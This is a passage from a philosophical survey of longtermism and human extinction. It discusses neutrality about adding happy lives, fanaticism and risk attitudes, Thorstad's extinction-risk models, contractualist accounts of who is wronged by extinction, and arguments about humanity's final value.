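| Unequal lives | 5 | 1 |
| Equal lives | 4 | 4 |

The equal lives are better than the unequal ones because the same people have more total well-being, shared equally. The unequal lives are not worse than Afryea living alone, because the only difference is an added life worth living. The equal lives are therefore not worse than Afryea living alone either, even though Afryea loses a unit of well-being. The neutral addition has cancelled out the badness of her loss, a feature John Broome calls "greedy" neutrality.

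Happy lives can cancel out miserable ones in the same way, so the asymmetry doesn't imply that extinction would be better. But Mogensen points out that happy lives can also cancel out good things. Suppose that adding Beom-seok with a life worth 1 would raise Afryea's life from 5 to 6. Two lives worth 5 would be better than lives worth 6 and 1, yet on this view they are not better than Afryea living alone at 5. So adding Beom-seok cannot make the outcome better, even though it benefits Afryea and adds a life worth living.

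This makes it hard for someone who accepts the asymmetry to argue that humanity's survival would be better than extinction, even if every future life were good and there were other reasons to value our survival. That is a serious problem for longtermists who focus on extinction, but much less of one for those who want to prevent future misery, since the asymmetry gives miserable lives their full weight.

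### Distrust of tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper. It might seem fanatical to spend $1 billion on a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe when the money would almost certainly help many people now. Pascal's Mugging is an extreme version of the same worry.

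The main reply is that refusing such gambles also has strange implications. Suppose a series of gambles starts with a certain gain of 1 unit, and each step cuts the chance of winning by a tenth and makes the prize a thousand times larger. Each step looks like an improvement, but after 132 steps the chance of winning is less than one in a million. If "better than" is transitive, someone who prefers the certain unit to the final gamble must reject at least one step, and so give up a thousandfold larger prize to avoid a slightly lower chance of winning. Wilkinson calls the general form of this attitude "Timidity" and finds it absurd, because it means refusing a slight increase in risk however large the gain.

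A prize can grow by making one person's life better or by going to more people. A critic could plausibly answer that there is a limit to how good one person's life can be. But a critic who thinks that reaching more people also stops making the prize better at some point is objecting to aggregation as well.

Wilkinson also argues from people's own interests. Suppose a project would give each future person a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic life instead of the certainty of a great one. If the fantastic life is good enough, the gamble is better for each of them, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. An anti-aggregationist who judges ex ante would agree. A critic who distrusts tiny probabilities must either reject the project or claim that the gamble is not better for each person.

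### Other people's attitudes to risk

Some philosophers think longtermists should be more cautious even when the probabilities are not tiny. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses an argument that begins with Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice, on which people may reasonably give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. To value a gamble, we start with the value of its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 units or nothing is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, although its expected value is 5.

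Buchak argues that we shouldn't impose our own attitude to risk on other people, and that if we don't know theirs, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. An even chance of 10 units or nothing would then be worth only about 1.67 units. Since we don't know future people's attitudes, she concludes that we should be very cautious on their behalf.

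Richard Pettigrew argues that risk aversion can make human extinction preferable to survival. Suppose humanity's survival has a 70 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. But if r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so extinction is preferable. Pettigrew presents such results as a reason to doubt the longtermist's method, not as advice to end humanity.

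Mogensen objects that Pettigrew applies caution to the wrong thing. Suppose we can either give Afryea and Beom-seok 5 units each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 10. The total is 10 either way, so caution about the total gives us no reason to prefer either option. But if r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth only 2.5 to each of them, and both would rather have 5. (Mogensen uses a more complicated example in which inequality cannot explain the preference.) If we want to respect people's attitudes to risk, we must work out what each option is worth to each person before combining the results.

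This method fails when we don't know who will exist. We can't calculate what a gamble is worth to Beom-seok if he doesn't exist in some of its outcomes. Mogensen finds it incredible that a person who never exists has a well-being of zero. On his view, such a person has no level of well-being, just as logic has no temperature. We could calculate each person's prospects on the assumption that they exist, but this can give absurd results. In one example, a gamble's value falls from 6.67 to 4.56 when the only change is that Csaba exists, with a life worth living, in an outcome where he otherwise wouldn't.

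We could also consider only people who are certain to exist. Mogensen thinks that is reasonable, but it makes the argument largely irrelevant to the far future. Pettigrew replies that we need to justify to the people affected only our attitude to risk, not the choice itself. This requirement seems too weak, since it would let us toss the coin even when both people would rather split the units.

Like ex ante contractualism, the argument from risk attitudes requires us to justify our choices to each person. But someone can respect people's attitudes to risk and still add up results across people. The argument also applies when only one person is affected. If we must choose for a stranger between a certain 4 units and an even chance of 10 or nothing, Buchak's principle favours the 4 units, while anti-aggregation gives no reason to refuse the gamble.

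### Thorstad's doubts about the numbers

Thorstad accepts the longtermist's method of adding up expected value, but argues that the totals are much smaller than longtermists think. *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, which is roughly what many longtermists estimate for this century, the future is worth only four times as much as a single century.

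Preventing extinction now is less valuable if we will probably die out soon anyway. In this model, where each century has value v and extinction risk r, reducing this century's risk by an amount f is worth f·v/r. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate assumes ten billion lives per century. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, a reduction of 1 in 100 million is then worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.2 = 500 lives, compared with their figure of a million.

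Longtermists can reply that the risk is high only for now. The table shows Thorstad's results if the risk stays at 20 per cent for a certain period and then falls. The figures give the value, in centuries of human life, of reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
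| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value can be very large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. For example, settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but most longtermists are more worried about engineered pandemics and AI, which could spread between nearby planets. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period.

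*Three mistakes* adds that longtermists often underestimate how much they are assuming. For example, Nick Bostrom calculates the value of raising humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years by 1 in 100 million. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of less than two in a million per century. Longtermists also often ignore other dangers. One study estimated that reducing biological risks would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that the cost would be between $50 and $200 if the total extinction risk were 20 per cent a century.

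These are good reasons to distrust the largest estimates, but they don't show that the expected value is small. Even a 1 per cent chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01 per cent contributes 1.6 centuries on its own to the value of the reduction in the table. The dispute is then about how much weight to give that possibility, and critics who distrust tiny probabilities may want to give it less.

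### Joining two objections

A longtermist who answers one objection may still face another. Improving the lives of people who will exist anyway avoids doubts about creating happy people, but each person may gain only a little. Preventing extreme suffering gives future people strong claims if we succeed, but our chance of success may be tiny. Wilkinson's arguments are about which outcomes and prospects are better, so someone who rejects aggregation only in deciding what we ought to do can accept all of his principles.

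Two objections can also support each other. Thorstad's figures are irrelevant to a strict non-aggregationist, because the number of lives does not affect the strongest claim, but they matter to a pluralist who would let one identified person die only to save more than 1,000 lives in expectation. If reducing the risk of extinction would save a million lives in expectation, as the longtermist estimates, this pluralist must do that rather than treat Arthur's ten patients. If it would save 500, or 50 for each patient, the pluralist should treat the patients.

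It can be hard to tell which objection explains an intuition. Heikkinen observes that effective altruists usually treat unease about tiny probabilities as a problem for decision theory, and suggests that part of it may be a problem for moral philosophy. We may be uneasy because some people lose a guaranteed benefit so that others can have a slight chance of one, which would be a concern about fairness between people.

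We can test this by changing who gets the prize. Suppose Mia can give up 1 unit for a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten million units herself. Then suppose she would instead lose the unit for a one-in-a-million chance that ten million other people get 1 unit each. The probability and the total prize are the same in both cases. Someone who objects only to the second gamble is concerned about how benefits and burdens are shared, which no theory about small probabilities will address. If they object equally to both, their problem is with the probability itself.

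Critics who combine objections should also check that they need both. Suppose someone opposes spending on extinction risks because future people are merely possible and because each would gain only a tiny chance of a benefit. If merely possible people have no claims, there is nothing to add up on their behalf, and the size of their chances doesn't matter. Otherwise, the objection depends on how weak their claims are. Curran argues that the claims are weak, but denies that this has anything to do with future people being merely possible. Her objection would lose much of its force if we became much better at shaping the far future, but someone who thinks that nobody has a claim to be created would have no reason to change their mind.

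## Who is wronged if humanity dies out

Someone who thinks that nobody has a claim to be created can still object to human extinction on behalf of people who already exist. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Rational life and civilisation would come to an end.
3. Existing people would suffer or die early.
4. Existing people would be psychologically harmed.

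Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can accept only harms to existing people as reasons against extinction. In her view, people who are never born have nothing to object to. The loss of civilisation, including music and mathematics, might make the universe poorer, but that is an impersonal objection, which contractualism excludes. A composer could object to losing an audience, and a couple to the despair of knowing they will never have grandchildren, because these are harms to living people.

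### Three ways of dying out

Suppose first that a nuclear war kills everyone within a few weeks. Eight billion people die early, most of them in pain and fear. Each of them has a strong claim against whoever starts the war, so starting it is gravely wrong even if we ignore everyone who might have lived later.

Anti-aggregationism does not weaken living people's objection to being killed in an extinction. If a war will certainly kill everyone this month, nobody has a competing claim to be saved, because any patient we treated instead of stopping the war would die with everyone else. Even a strict non-aggregationist must therefore stop the war rather than treat the patient. Anti-aggregationism conflicts with longtermism only when extinction is unlikely or distant.

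Suppose that someone secretly releases a gas that kills everyone painlessly in their sleep. Nobody suffers or is afraid, but everyone loses the rest of their life. Releasing the gas is therefore wrong for the same reason that killing one person in their sleep is wrong. Each victim's claim would be just as strong if the gas killed nobody else.

Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and everyone dies of old age, the last of them about a century later. If nobody regrets the decision and the last people are well cared for, none of the harms that Finneron-Burns accepts as reasons against extinction occurs, and dying out in this way seems to wrong nobody. But if a government sterilised people against their will, those who wanted children would have a strong objection.

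Longtermists who add up lives see much less difference between the three cases. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, each case prevents 100 trillion future lives. The early deaths of eight billion people add less than 0.01 per cent to that number.

Many people who are not longtermists will also find it hard to accept that voluntary extinction would be permissible. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two groups of Americans and one group of Chinese people. In each group, between 66 and 70 per cent said it would be bad if humanity died out in the next 100 years. Respondents thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to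 protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Only the last is clearly a harm to existing people.

But Coleman and colleagues asked how bad extinction would be, not whether anyone would be acting wrongly. A contractualist can agree that voluntary extinction would be a great pity and still deny that anyone must have a child to prevent it. The 21 to 27 per cent of respondents who thought extinction would be neither good nor bad will find that denial easier to accept.

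### Sacrifices for posterity

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong somebody. Many people in the past gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity. If we let humanity die out, we make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, although he has no duty to and it will shorten his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard conclude that when someone goes beyond their duty and makes a great sacrifice so that others can achieve a greater good, those others wrong that person if they fail to promote it.

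In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. A soldier who died in 1944 may already have helped several generations to live in freedom, and we might think that was enough. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and that making it more worthwhile is always better.

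Kaczmarek and Beard also answer Finneron-Burns's objection that we can betray someone's trust only if we have agreed to something. Suppose you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping that they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen. Finneron-Burns thinks they have not betrayed your trust. Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours have betrayed it but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. On this view, a past sacrifice gives us a reason to act, but other reasons can outweigh it.

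A third dispute is about whether creating happy people benefits them. Finneron-Burns objects that the argument assumes this. Kaczmarek and Beard admit the assumption, but point out that in their argument only the people who made the sacrifices have claims, not possible people. They defend the assumption by observing that we are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war in the twentieth century. Many of us would never have been born if there had been a war, so preventing it did not make us better off than we would have been, yet our gratitude seems appropriate.

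The main difficulty is that most of the people who made these sacrifices are dead, and it is hard to see how anything we do now could benefit a soldier who died in 1944. One answer is that people have interests in things they will never experience. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks us to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our deaths. Few of us would say this doesn't matter just because we won't be there.

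This shows that people care about what happens after they die, but it doesn't show that those events can harm them. Philosophers dispute whether the dead can be harmed. Still, most people think we should keep a promise to a friend who has since died, so the dead plausibly have some claims. These claims seem fairly weak, since almost anyone would break such a promise to save a stranger's life.

Kaczmarek and Beard's reply about degrees also creates a problem for anti-aggregationists. If a sacrifice becomes more worthwhile with every person who benefits, the soldier's claim may keep growing with the number of people who could live in the future. Suppose an engineer ruined her health to build the railway in Late Train because she wanted people to arrive on time. Each late passenger makes her sacrifice slightly less worthwhile. If her claim grew without limit, with enough passengers we would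 have to let the train run over the man on the track. Anti-aggregationists refuse to add up the passengers' claims, but they would then be adding up the same delays within the engineer's claim.

Anti-aggregationists must therefore limit the strength of such claims. One natural limit is what the person gave up, so Michael's claim could never be stronger than a claim to ten years of life. But then a past person's claim would be about equally strong whether a billion or 100 trillion people might live after us.

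Kaczmarek and Beard accept other limits on what we owe past people. Those people cannot oblige us to give up more than they did, and our obligations to them should broadly fit our own long-term interests and our idea of a good life. If everyone would much rather not have children, the second limit probably leaves them free not to. Past sacrifices may then make voluntary extinction wrong in one respect without giving anybody a duty to prevent it.

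### What the living lose without successors

Extinction might also harm living people by making their own lives less worthwhile. Scheffler tests this with P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than 25 years and everyone knows that humanity will soon be gone. Nobody in this example dies early, whereas his asteroid kills people we love. Scheffler conjectures that people in the novel's situation would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do.

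This is easiest to see with projects that take a long time to succeed or mainly benefit later generations. Cancer research does both. Other examples are writing for future readers and trying to keep a tradition or a nation alive. Scheffler thinks that even reading novels or enjoying a good meal might become less rewarding, though he is less sure about this. Some things, such as friendship and relief from severe pain, would matter to people as much as before.

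Scheffler concludes that our selfishness has limits, because in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die within about a century, and nobody treats this as an emergency. But we would consider it a catastrophe if no more children were born, even though no living person would die any sooner.

According to Scheffler, we think the value of our projects depends on whether people will come after us, not just on whether we believe they will. If no one will, we wouldn't think a drug could restore that value by giving us a false belief in posterity. If we are right, people can lose something through an extinction they never foresee. A researcher who dies in her sleep along with everyone else loses the rest of her life, and the work she has already done loses much of its point.

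How strong a claim this gives each person depends on how much they really lose, which may be less than they would feel they had lost. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, argues that most people's lives need not be worse overall. In one example, Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by morning, so only the people who attend will ever see it. If Alice learns that humanity has become infertile, Timmerman thinks she has no reason to value the sculpture less, because the same people will enjoy it just as much. Most jobs and hobbies are mainly meant to affect people who already exist. People who have lost a project that depended on posterity could take up one that doesn't, as a cancer researcher might turn to caring for patients.

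The sculpture example is persuasive but unusually self-contained. Someone who has spent thirty years restoring a forest cannot easily find a substitute. Timmerman's argument supports the view that the loss would vary greatly between people and be modest for many of them.

Suppose that humanity's extinction makes the remaining forty years of a typical person's life 10 per cent less good, which is equivalent to losing four good years. That person's claim against extinction is then a tenth as strong as a claim to be saved from death at the same age. If a claim must be at least half as strong as a competing claim to count against it, these claims don't count against a single death, even though eight billion people have them. They would count if people lost at least half of what made the rest of their lives worth living. Something like this happens in James's novel, where more people kill themselves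 and most of the others become listless and depressed.

These claims hardly depend on how long humanity would otherwise last. A cure for cancer is useful only if there are patients in the coming centuries, but few people are working on anything that would be less worthwhile if humanity lasted 10,000 years instead of a million.

### The last generation

The youngest people have the most to fear from an end to births. As Scheffler points out, nobody would be left to look after them in old age or to produce the food and medicine they needed. Young people who expected this might be less willing to support their own elders, so the harm could spread to older generations. Even if people stopped having children voluntarily, some could therefore be left to die of hunger or treatable illness, and those who were children when births stopped would have had no say in the decision.

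The last people would have a strong claim to escape hunger and untreated illness, but meeting it doesn't always require us to keep having children. Scheffler mentions that robots might look after them. He thinks we would still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe in that case. But the last people would have no complaint of neglect, because their claim is to care, and the rest of us could satisfy it by preparing well enough.

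Having more children would only postpone the problem. Scheffler accepts that humanity will end at some point, so some generation must be the last. If we have children who can care for today's youngest people, those children or their descendants will eventually face the same difficulty. Postponing it may still help, because later generations could be better prepared and a slowly shrinking population could leave fewer people without help. But someone who grows old alone a million years from now has as strong a claim as someone who does so this century.

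A slow, violent collapse could be worse than instant extinction. Suppose a war destroys most of the world's crops, and the survivors starve over several years after watching their families die. They suffer much more than people who die on the first day. If we compare individual claims and act on the strongest, we may therefore have more reason to prevent a slow collapse than an instant extinction, even if some people survive the collapse and humanity recovers.

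### Killing 99 per cent and killing everyone

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone (*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Practical Ethics, 2019). He thought the difference between killing 99 per cent and killing everyone was greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

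He seems to have been right about that. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They thought we should prevent human extinction, but generally didn't think it would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Perhaps when the victims are human, we think mostly about the deaths of so many existing people.

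A theory based on the claims of the living supports the majority view that killing the first 99 per cent of people is a greater loss than killing the last 1 per cent. In a population of eight billion, the first 99 per cent is 7.92 billion deaths and the last 1 per cent is 80 million. Longtermists also count the 100 trillion future lives that the last 80 million deaths would prevent, which makes the loss more than 12,000 times as great as that of the first 7.92 billion deaths.

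Scheffler's argument narrows the gap between the majority and Parfit but does not close it. Suppose that an early death deprives each victim of forty good years, and that losing posterity deprives each of the eight billion people of four, including those killed in the war. Killing 99 per cent of people then destroys about 317 billion good years, and killing the rest, which also ends posterity, destroys about 35 billion more. The second loss would be larger only if losing posterity deprived each person of more than 39 good years, which would make it almost as bad as an early death. Past people's claims could make up the difference only if we added together a vast number of weak claims, which anti-aggregationists refuse to do.

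This affects what we should do as well as how we rank disasters. Suppose a plague will kill everyone who doesn't receive a drug, and we can get the drug to only one of two places. In one, it will save 10,000 people who can have children and rebuild the population. In the other, it will save a million people of the same age who cannot have children but can live out their lives in comfort. Everyone has an equally strong claim to escape death. So unless other people's interest in posterity can justify saving the 10,000, a partial aggregationist must save the million, and humanity will die out with them. Many people who reject the longtermist's sum will still feel that we should save the 10,000.

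Anyone who shares that feeling needs an explanation other than the claims considered so far. Parfit describes one that appeals to the arts, the sciences and moral progress rather than to the number of happy lives. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes his remark that the highest achievements of these kinds "would come in future centuries". Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, similarly argues that extinction would be bad because it would leave long undertakings such as science incomplete. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would leave survivors who could eventually resume these undertakings, but extinction would not.

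On this explanation, the difference between the two wars depends on whether the survivors can recover. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can never rebuild the population. She suspects that most of us would see little point in humanity surviving in that form. If the 1 per cent who survived a nuclear war were also unable to rebuild the population, their survival would do nothing for the arts or sciences, though each of them would still have a claim not to be killed.

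## Reasons to preserve humanity that are not anyone's claim

Anti-aggregationists can't add up future lives to justify giving the plague drug to the 10,000 people who can rebuild the population rather than to the million who cannot. Several philosophers have suggested a different justification, that humanity's survival matters in itself.

### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two explanations of why we should ensure that humanity survives. The first is that we have a reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The second, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that trying to keep it in existence is the appropriate response.

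As Mogensen explains the argument, humanity has this value because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and recognising that something is valuable involves caring about its continued existence. For example, someone who values a language wants people to keep speaking it but need not want as many speakers as possible.

Suppose the Earth could support either eight billion or 16 billion equally happy people for the next thousand years. If we ought to maximise the number of happy lives, we have a strong reason to choose the larger population. Humanity's final value gives us no such reason, because humanity exists either way. This fits what most people seem to want, which is for humanity to last rather than to be as numerous as possible. It also fits Frick's neutrality about extra happy lives.

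Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on" (quoted in Fanciullo 2024, *Why prevent human extinction?*). He thinks that if our descendants' lives were not worth living, other considerations would presumably outweigh or cancel the reason to preserve humanity.

It is less clear what has to survive. Finneron-Burns doubts that most people use "humanity" to mean only all living humans, and suggests they treat it almost as a corporate entity, independent of its members. That would explain why humanity can outlast everyone now alive. But if humanity's value comes from certain capacities, another species with the same capacities might be just as valuable, and our extinction would then matter less if such a species replaced us.

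### Utopia, dystopia and rational activity

Most people would think it terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton argues that utilitarians cannot explain this difference, because a dystopia may contain more happiness in total. For example, a dystopia of 200 billion people with 1 unit of happiness each contains twice as much happiness as a utopia of one billion people with 100 units each.

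Clifton considers the alternative view that we should postpone extinction so that rational activity continues. He concludes that this view faces objections analogous to those against the utilitarian view, and harder to answer, even though it might seem to capture what is special about humanity. Critics of utilitarianism often say that we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people. Clifton similarly objects that "we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people".

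It also seems difficult to explain in terms of rational activity why utopia is better than dystopia. A dictator's engineers, informers and prisoners all reason, often very hard. If more reasoning is better, a populous dystopia may again be better than a less populous utopia. If it matters only that some reasoning continues, the two futures are equally good.

Frick's view avoids the objection about creating rational people, since he values humanity as a whole rather than each new instance of rationality. But he can distinguish a utopia from a dystopia only by appealing to how well people live, so he needs an account of how humanity's value and people's well-being combine.

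### Fanciullo's objection

Fanciullo argues that no such account is satisfactory. He groups Frick's view with others that find something valuable in humanity's existence besides the well-being of future people, including Kaczmarek and Beard's view about past sacrifices. He compares extinction, in which people simply stop having children and the last generation lives out its life, with three alternatives:

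- People continue to be born indefinitely, but all their lives are miserable.
- People continue to be born indefinitely, but all their lives are barely not worth living.
- People continue to be born indefinitely, and all their lives are barely worth living.

Fanciullo thinks extinction is better than the first two futures but worse than the third, and expects defenders of humanity's value to agree. He then imagines moving from the third future to the second by making one life at a time slightly worse. Suppose, for example, that there will be 1,000 future people, each with a life worth either 1 or −1, that humanity's survival adds a further 100, and that extinction is worth 0.

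| Lives worth 1 | Lives worth −1 | Total well-being | Total including humanity's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 |

Someone who counts only well-being will prefer extinction as soon as the total falls below zero. Someone who also values humanity must decide whether survival is still better in the third row, where bad lives barely outnumber good ones. If it is not, Fanciullo argues, humanity's value amounts to no more than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If it is, survival must stop being better at some later point. In the table that happens when 450 good lives remain, but only because humanity's value is set at 100 rather than 10 or 500, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose a figure.

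Defenders could say that survival and extinction are imprecisely equal in the middle of the range. Parfit illustrated imprecise equality with Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, since one more paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent. But defenders must still say where survival stops being imprecisely equal to extinction and becomes worse, and any point they choose seems arbitrary.

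Fanciullo concedes that this does not prove such views false, because there may be a correct figure that we cannot identify. The difficulty is also common. We cannot say exactly how large a benefit justifies breaking a promise, but we don't conclude that promises have no weight. Even someone who counts only well-being must decide how many pleasant lives make up for a life of torture, a question Fanciullo avoids by making every life in his example barely good or barely bad. His objection matters more to longtermists, who need humanity's value to be extremely large and must have some reason to think it is.

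### Conditional value

One response is that humanity has its additional value only if people's lives go well enough. Suppose survival adds 100 to an outcome as long as total well-being is not negative. The third row of the table is then worth −2, so extinction is better.

Fanciullo (2024) thought this made humanity's value relatively tiny, because it would affect the choice between survival and extinction only when well-being came to exactly zero. But the condition determines when the value counts, not how large it is. Suppose future well-being will total 10, humanity's value adds another 100, and we can prevent extinction only by giving up 50 units ourselves. The sacrifice isn't worth making if we count only well-being, but it clearly is if we also count humanity's value.

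Fanciullo has since come to see more promise in such views. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) distinguishes "outright" views from conditional ones and concludes that recent objections are a problem for outright views, but that many conditional views avoid them entirely. Many conditions are possible, each with its own advantages and disadvantages, and Fanciullo thinks conditional views still face a challenge.

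One problem with the simple condition is that it makes an outcome's value drop suddenly. Between the second and third rows of the table, one person loses 2 units, but the outcome's value falls from 100 to −2. Defenders could avoid this by making humanity's value grow gradually as people's lives improve, though they would then have to say how quickly. A condition based on how well each person lives, rather than on the total, would also help account for Clifton's contrast. Only the loss of the utopia would then be a loss of great final value, however many people lived in the dystopia.

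### Whether humanity deserves preserving

Mogensen interprets Frick's view as a form of conservatism in G. A. Cohen's sense, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. He thinks the view gives us weaker reasons to preserve humanity than Frick supposes.

Part of the trouble comes from combining the claim that humanity has final value with neutrality about happy lives. If that neutrality is "greedy", the happy lives that humanity's survival brings could cancel out humanity's final value. A conservative might reply that we should preserve humanity because that is the proper response to something valuable, whether or not the outcome is better. Mogensen's argument would not apply to that reason, but longtermists usually appeal to reasons to produce the best outcome, and this would not be one.

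Mogensen also questions whether humanity is a suitable object of conservative concern. Cohen applies the idea to things that are valuable on the whole, and excludes unjust social arrangements even if they have some good features. Humanity has remarkable capacities but is also capable of great evil. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. That seems too harsh, since most people had no part in the crime, but it shows that admiring our best qualities is not enough to establish that humanity is valuable on the whole.

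A conservative should care about other species too. Over the past 500 years, human activity has driven species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians extinct at least as fast as they died out in the great mass extinctions, and Mogensen cites an estimate that total losses could become comparable within as little as three centuries. If species have final value, human survival may threaten a great deal of it. This gives us a reason to change how we live, and it counts against human survival only if we won't make that change.

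### Whether a longer future is worth more

Handfield points out in *A good exit* that the universe will eventually become too cold for life, so humanity can only postpone extinction. This undermines the idea that humanity's final value is all or nothing because it either survives or doesn't. If all that mattered were that humanity existed at some time, we would already have secured its value, so a reason to postpone extinction must come from what the extra time adds.

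Handfield thinks the strongest reasons to postpone human extinction are the projects and attachments of the last few generations, which are reasons for those people in particular. He expects that impartial reasons will at some point favour ending the species sooner, because creating people makes things worse if their lives are wretched enough.

Philosophers who value humanity for its achievements disagree about how to combine those achievements over time. If humanity's achievements are worth 100 in one millennium, 90 in the next and 50 in a third, including the third raises the total from 190 to 240, lowers the average from 95 to 80, and leaves the peak at 100. Mogensen finds averaging much more plausible for achievements than for well-being. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. In his remark about the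 highest achievements still to come, Parfit seems to give weight only to the peak, which extra time may or may not raise.

Knutzen's concern about unfinished business, which develops an idea of Jonathan Bennett's, gives us a reason to continue until the business is done. Some of it, such as understanding the laws of physics, might take a thousand years, but it is hard to think of any that would take a million.

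Conservatism better supports wanting a long future, since people who love something usually want it to last. If every extra century of humanity's existence were equally valuable, a million years would be worth 10,000 times as much as one century. An anti-aggregationist might accept this sum, because humanity is one continuing thing, and adding up its centuries is more like adding up the days of one person's life than different people's headaches. But it is unclear why twice as many centuries should be twice as good if, as Frick thinks, having twice as many people is not.

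### Weighing humanity against a patient

Suppose we must choose between guaranteeing humanity's survival and saving a patient who will otherwise die. On Scanlon's theory, the patient has a powerful personal objection to being left to die, and humanity's final value gives nobody an objection on the other side. If we set aside other people's claims against extinction, a contractualist must therefore say that letting the patient die is wrong.

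Scanlon allows that people have a personal interest in being free to respond to impersonal values, so someone could object to a principle that never let them spend time or money on protecting the Grand Canyon or the human species. This could help justify a career spent trying to prevent extinction. But the justification rests on the freedom of the person who chooses the career, so it doesn't give anyone else a duty to do the same, and it is weaker than the patient's objection.

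Pluralists, who think individual claims are only part of morality, can weigh humanity's value directly against the patient's claim. Unlike the longtermist's sum, that value is not made up of trillions of small claims, so preferring it to one person's life is not like letting a man die so that a train can arrive on time. But we cannot use rules for comparing claims, such as Voorhoeve's, to decide how much weight humanity's value should get.

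The choices people would make give us a rough measure of how much they value humanity's survival. Most people would rescue a stranger from a burning museum before any painting, so great final value does not automatically outweigh a life. But someone who would save the 10,000 people in the plague case accepts 990,000 more deaths to preserve humanity, so they must think its survival is worth at least about a million lives.

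### A small chance of preserving something great

Few real projects guarantee humanity's survival. If we scale humanity's final value by how much a project changes the risk of extinction, we can calculate how many deaths that change would be worth.

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | If survival is worth 1 million deaths | If survival is worth 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 50,000 | 50 million |
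| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 10 |

The last row shows the reduction in extinction risk that Greaves and MacAskill equate with saving a million lives. But humanity's final value is the value of one thing, so we cannot multiply it by 100 trillion people. Even someone who thought humanity's survival was worth a billion deaths would have no more reason to reduce the risk by this amount than to save ten patients.

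The result is similar if humanity's value grows with time. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, reducing the risk of its immediate extinction by 1 in 100 million adds less than four days to its expected future. In Thorstad's model, with a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, reducing this century's risk by the same amount adds about two and a half minutes. A few more days of humanity's existence may have some value apart from the happiness they contain, but that value would hardly outweigh the lives of ten people.

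Someone could refuse to reduce humanity's value in this way, perhaps because Frick's argument is about being disposed to protect humanity, not about maximising anything. But if reducing even the slightest risk to humanity took priority over treating a patient, we could hardly ever treat patients, since the money could almost always be spent on something that might make extinction a little less likely. A sensible disposition to protect something valuable must be sensitive to how much our actions protect it.

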